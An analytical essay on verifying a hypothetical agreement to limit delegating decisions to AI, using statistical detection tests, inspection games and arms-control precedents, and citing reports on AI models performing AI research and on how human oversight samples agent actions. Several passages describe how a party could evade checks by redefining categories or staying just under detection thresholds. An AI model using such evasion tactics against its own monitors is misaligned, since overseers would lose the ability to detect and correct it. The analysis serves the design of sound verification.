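Delegation can't be counted in a standard unit, such as a warhead or 8 kg of plutonium, because some decisions matter far more than others. The parties could set a separate limit for each kind of decision, such as 300 a month for account closures, three for strikes and none for nuclear launches. These limits would be political compromises, because no physical fact determines them.

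There is also no clear moment when the review becomes nominal and the agreement is breached. Officers who spend ten minutes on a file this year might spend nine next year and eight the year after. They might still open every file but stop telephoning customers. Each change could be a sensible way to save time.

A could also redefine the categories. Suppose A makes 10,000 decisions a month, and each month it reclassifies another 100 of them, all closures, as "account maintenance", which the agreement does not cover, and gives them to software. After two years, the agreement no longer covers 2,400 of the 10,000 monthly decisions. If software also settles 2 per cent of the remaining 7,600, A can truthfully report a share of 2 per cent, although software now settles more than a quarter of the original 10,000. The agreement should therefore require B's consent to any change in definitions, and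 A should report the figures under both the old and the new definitions for some years after a change.

Human skill also decays, so excessive delegation can be harder to reverse than the diversion of plutonium, which a state can undo by returning the material. A bank that promises to resume human review may find that its experienced officers have left and that those who stayed have not handled a difficult case in years.

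### Measuring timeliness by the time needed to recover

Nitze's test is whether B can respond to a violation in time. Under an agreement on delegation, B could nearly always pass, because it could respond within days by delegating its own decisions. But then both sides would be delegating, which the agreement was meant to prevent. The agreement is worth saving only if A can still return to human review, so B should detect a violation before that return would take too long.

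Recovery time depends on how many trained people remain. Suppose A needs twelve reviewers, training takes six months, and each experienced reviewer can train two recruits at a time.

| Trained reviewers left | Time to get back to twelve |
|---|---|
| 4 to 11 | 6 months |
| 2 or 3 | 12 months |
| 1 | 18 months |
| None | Unknown, since A must find trainers elsewhere |

If A lost one reviewer every two months, it would go from twelve to three in 18 months. To keep recovery within six months, the parties would have to find the violation, settle any dispute about it and begin hiring before A was down to three. With yearly inspections, they might not find the violation for twelve months, which would leave six for the dispute. Monthly checks could leave more than a year.

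Harack and colleagues distinguish between the times when a party acts, commits to a record, submits to a check and faces enforcement. They note that the verifier generally wants short gaps between these steps, while the inspected party may prefer longer ones to protect its secrets. With a limit based on recovery time, the parties could work out how much delay is acceptable.

A party could misstate its recovery time, or not know it. The parties could measure it with drills in which A switches off the AI system for a week and its officers decide the cases alone. If the officers can handle only 60 per cent of the normal volume, or make far more mistakes than they did two years earlier, A has already lost some of its capacity to decide cases without AI. A drill might be too dangerous for a headquarters at war. A could also bring in retired officers to improve its results, so B should check who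 took part.

For some decisions, recovery time is the wrong measure. If A delegates the decision to launch nuclear weapons, B needs to know about it before A uses the weapons, no matter how quickly A could put its officers back in charge.

### A share that rises a quarter of a point a month

Suppose A declares that 2 per cent of its covered decisions receive no real human review, perhaps because of emergencies and staff shortages, and B accepts this. The true share then rises by 0.25 percentage points a month, reaching 5 per cent in the twelfth month. B samples 200 decisions a month, and its testers classify each one as reviewed or unreviewed.

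When the share is 2 per cent, a sample contains four unreviewed decisions on average. One rule is to raise an alarm whenever a single month's sample contains ten or more. If A complies, this rule raises a false alarm in about 0.75 per cent of months, or once in 11 years.

This rule forgets each month's result as soon as the next begins. A cumulative-sum test keeps a running score:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*).

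Here *x*ₜ is the number of unreviewed decisions in month *t*'s sample, and *k* is an allowance that B subtracts every month. The score starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so A cannot use good months to offset later bad ones. B might set *k* at 5, halfway between the four unreviewed decisions expected at the declared share and the six expected at 3 per cent, and raise an alarm when the score reaches 8. Six months might go as follows.

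| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed decisions in the sample | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The cumulative test raises an alarm in month 6, although no single month has reached ten. The next table compares the two rules across many possible random outcomes.

| | Monthly threshold of 10 | Cumulative test |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to a false alarm if A complies | 11 years | 15 years |
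| Average time to an alarm under the steady rise | 7.3 months | 6.8 months |
| Chance of an alarm within nine months of the rise starting | 78% | 92% |
| Average time to an alarm if the share jumps to 3 per cent and stays there | 12.4 months | 7.8 months |

The cumulative test does better on every line, but under the steady rise it saves only about two weeks on average, and its main advantage is that it seldom takes very long. It helps much more when A raises the share a little and then stops, which is what a careful cheat would do if B used only a monthly threshold.

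Even the better test is slow compared with the cheating. After seven months the true share is 3.75 per cent, nearly twice the declared figure, and software has settled 700 more decisions than A declared. But this is still early relative to recovery time, because reviewing the seventh month's extra decisions would take only about a fifth of one reviewer's time, so A has had little reason to dismiss anyone.

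### Baselines and mistakes in the count

The comparison works only if the baseline stays at 2 per cent. If B compared each month with the one before, it would be looking for a difference of half a decision in a sample of 200, which is too small for any test to detect. Resetting the baseline every January to the previous year's average would be nearly as bad, since A's first-year average of about 3.6 per cent would become the new baseline.

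Testers' mistakes can also lead to a false accusation. Suppose A complies, but the testers wrongly classify 1 per cent of the reviewed decisions as unreviewed. That adds about two apparently unreviewed decisions to the average sample, so A's unreviewed share appears to be 3 per cent, and the cumulative test would lead to an accusation after about eight months. The parties should measure the testers' error rate on cases with known answers before they choose *k*.

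The United States once made this kind of mistake when judging whether Soviet nuclear tests exceeded a treaty's size limit. Officials estimated the size of each explosion from seismic readings and had to correct for the different rocks at the American and Soviet test sites. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on the issue in 1987, recalls that their correction was much too low, which made the Soviet explosions look too large. Three agencies thought the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty and three disagreed. President Reagan broke the tie by alleging a "likely" violation. His successor, George H. W. Bush, withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site. Hafemeister believes politics influenced the original finding, because the finding eased pressure on the United States to accept a complete test ban.

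### From under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months

The assumed rate of a quarter of a point a month may be far too slow. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. It also included measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

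The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, but no work had reached AL5.

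If the rise was steady, it was about four percentage points a month, nearly 17 times as fast as in the example above. A bank that delegated decisions at that rate and cut its staff to match would lose about one of twelve reviewers every two months. B's monthly sample would usually reveal this within a month or two, but a yearly inspection might come only after a quarter or more of the work had shifted to AI.

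AI can lead work without breaching a limit on delegation. The human supervisor at AL4 might study the results and reject half of them, or might accept them all. The index measures how much of the work Claude does, while an agreement on delegation would concern who makes the decisions in that work.

According to Anthropic's oversight figures, its most-used internal platform ran about 30,000 agents at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Software checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human. That is roughly one human review for every four or five million decisions, not counting the checks that engineers make on their own agents' work.

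The index is weak evidence to offer a rival. Anthropic chose the method, supplied the records (including Slack messages), and used its own models to rate the work. It also has reasons to want a high figure, which may impress investors and support its case for slowing the industry down, but under an agreement it would want a low one. Small changes in what counts as "most of a task" could change the result even if the work stayed the same. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other companies could produce the same index and have third parties validate it.

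Staff surveys have similar problems. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and level of detail, and noted that its own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

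Measures that leave traces outside the research team would be harder to adjust. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests several, including capital's share of research spending. If a company's computing bill tripled while its research payroll stayed the same, an auditor could see this in the accounts. This would not prove delegation, since large experiments also need computing power, but it could lead the auditor to ask closer questions.

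### An outside assessment with most of its evidence missing

METR has since examined Anthropic more closely, with extensive access to private data, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

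According to the summary in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. If an agreement had forbidden more than a doubling, this evidence could not have shown whether Anthropic had complied.

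A related disagreement is about a threshold Anthropic set for itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two organisations are not rivals and worked from much of the same private evidence. Two governments would probably find it harder to agree, so they should define their thresholds by things both can count.

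### When the cheat plans around the inspector

In the drift example, A's behaviour is fixed, but in practice A would adapt to B's checks. Inspection games are mathematical models in which an inspector and a possible cheat each choose a strategy, knowing that the other is doing the same. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed an early one in 1962.

Suppose that B can thoroughly inspect any month's decisions and will always find delegation if it does. A gains 2 points from a month of undetected delegation and loses 6 if B catches it. If B inspects a share *q* of months, chosen at random, A can expect

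2(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 2 − 8*q*

from delegating. This falls to zero when *q* is one quarter.

Suppose B loses 1 point when it inspects and 10 points for a month of undetected delegation, and an inspection prevents the larger loss. If A delegates in a share *r* of months, B loses an average of 10*r* points per month by not inspecting, so inspecting and not inspecting are equally good for B when *r* is one tenth. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, B inspects one month in four and A cheats in one month in ten.

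In this model, a heavier penalty reduces how often B needs to inspect but not how often A cheats. If A loses 12 points when caught instead of 6, B needs to inspect only one month in seven, but A still cheats in one month in ten because that rate depends only on B's costs. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the cheating.

The result changes if B can commit in advance to an inspection rate. If the agreement obliges B to inspect slightly more than one month in four, A always does better by complying. Without that obligation, B would be tempted to save money by inspecting less once A seemed honest. The parties should therefore write the inspection rate into the agreement and draw the months by lot, so that neither can lower the rate or predict which months will be inspected.

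A could also try to evade the cumulative test by holding its share of unreviewed decisions just under 2.5 per cent, so that the average sample stays within the allowance of 5. It would gain nearly 50 unreviewed decisions a month, though random variation would still raise an alarm sooner than if A complied. B could respond by varying the sample size without warning, or by occasionally inspecting 2,000 decisions, which should contain 40 unreviewed ones at the declared share and 50 at the higher one. It would take several samples of that size to tell the two shares apart.

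### What follows detection

In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the strategist Fred Iklé argued that detection deters a cheat only if the cheat expects the other side to respond in a way that outweighs the gains. He doubted that governments would always respond this way, because a response costs money and takes political effort, and leaders who negotiated an agreement may not want to admit that it is failing. Gradual cheating makes inaction easier, since each month's evidence is weak and waiting another month always seems reasonable.

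New START shows how ambiguous the evidence can become. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending the notifications that American monitoring relied on. The State Department (2025) reported that it "cannot certify" Russia's compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an official assessment that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. The question was still unresolved when the treaty expired in February 2026. "Cannot certify" is a useful verdict because it withholds credit for compliance without claiming proof of a breach.

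Many small breaches have ordinary causes. Hafemeister reviews six Soviet violations that the US government listed under the 1987 missile treaty. They include two missiles left at a base and a ten-day refusal to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving the Votkinsk plant. He judges none of them militarily significant and attributes most to sloppiness or disputes about procedure. The parties settled several through discussion, with the Soviet side changing how it moved missiles and both sides redrawing the boundaries of two sites. Over the same period, the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles. If the United States had withdrawn over the six violations, it would have lost far more than it gained.

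When the cumulative test raises an alarm, B could first take a larger sample. Of 1,000 new decisions, about 20 should be unreviewed if A complies and about 37 if the unreviewed share has reached 3.75 per cent. If B treats 29 or more as confirmation of cheating, it will accuse a compliant A about 3 per cent of the time and miss cheating at the 3.75 per cent level about 6 per cent of the time. B could then strengthen its response as the evidence of cheating grows.

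| What B has found | Response |
|---|---|
| The cumulative score reaches 8 | A explains within a month, and B draws the larger sample |
| The larger sample confirms the excess | A restores human review by an agreed date and pays for extra inspections |
| The excess continues after that date | B suspends a benefit, such as access to shared research |
| A falsifies records or dismisses most of its reviewers | B may suspend the agreement |

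The first response should be mild, because a test that B repeats every month across many offices will raise some false alarms. For stronger responses, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the verification equipment, so that no single party can abuse it.

B should be cautious about responding in kind. During a later dispute over the same missile treaty, the United States considered new missiles of its own, partly to give Russia a reason to settle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. If B responded to A's delegation by delegating more, it would weaken its own reviewers' skills, and both sides would then need to recover. Suspending trade or research benefits would put pressure on A without this effect.

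Withdrawing from an agreement ends the means of checking compliance as well as the limit. A witness at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives argued that violations are easier to expose, counter and reverse inside a treaty than outside it. A more flexible view, in testimony published by the Carnegie Endowment, is that a country should leave whenever doing so improves its security on balance. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the missile treaty. Russia kept the weapon, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Those five years are much longer than the recovery time of most offices, so an agreement on delegation would need deadlines for each stage of a dispute.

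### Small gains and moving norms

One reason to tolerate small cheating is that it brings small gains. In the drift example, A saves about 29 hours of work in the seventh month. No rival would change its strategy for that, and an accusation could make both sides lose a valuable agreement. Hafemeister's account of the missile treaty supports this view.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War critique, rejects it. The conservative think tank argued that American officials had wrongly dismissed hidden advantages as insignificant and had relied too much on a joint commission to resolve complaints. It listed the installation of missile-tracking radar among the serious violations. Hafemeister agrees that a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly breached the treaty on missile defences, but he disputes the breach's importance because the radar could not have helped much to shoot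 down American missiles.

For delegation, the stronger argument against tolerating small differences is that each side learns to accept larger shares. Suppose A and B each overlook a lead of one percentage point by the other and then match it. A moves from 2 to 3 per cent, B follows, and A moves to 4. After ten rounds both have reached 12 per cent, though neither was ever more than one point ahead. Managers who see no objection to 3 per cent will plan next year's staffing around it. The Arms Control Association reports that weak verification has historically encouraged violations and hindered appropriate responses.

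The gains from each step may therefore be small while the loss from all of them is large, especially once reviewers begin to leave. To prevent this, B needs to record each small excess against the original 2 per cent limit and require A to correct it by a fixed date, but it does not need to punish every one. If both sides decide that 3 per cent is acceptable, they can amend the agreement openly, so that the new limit is negotiated rather than set by A's conduct.
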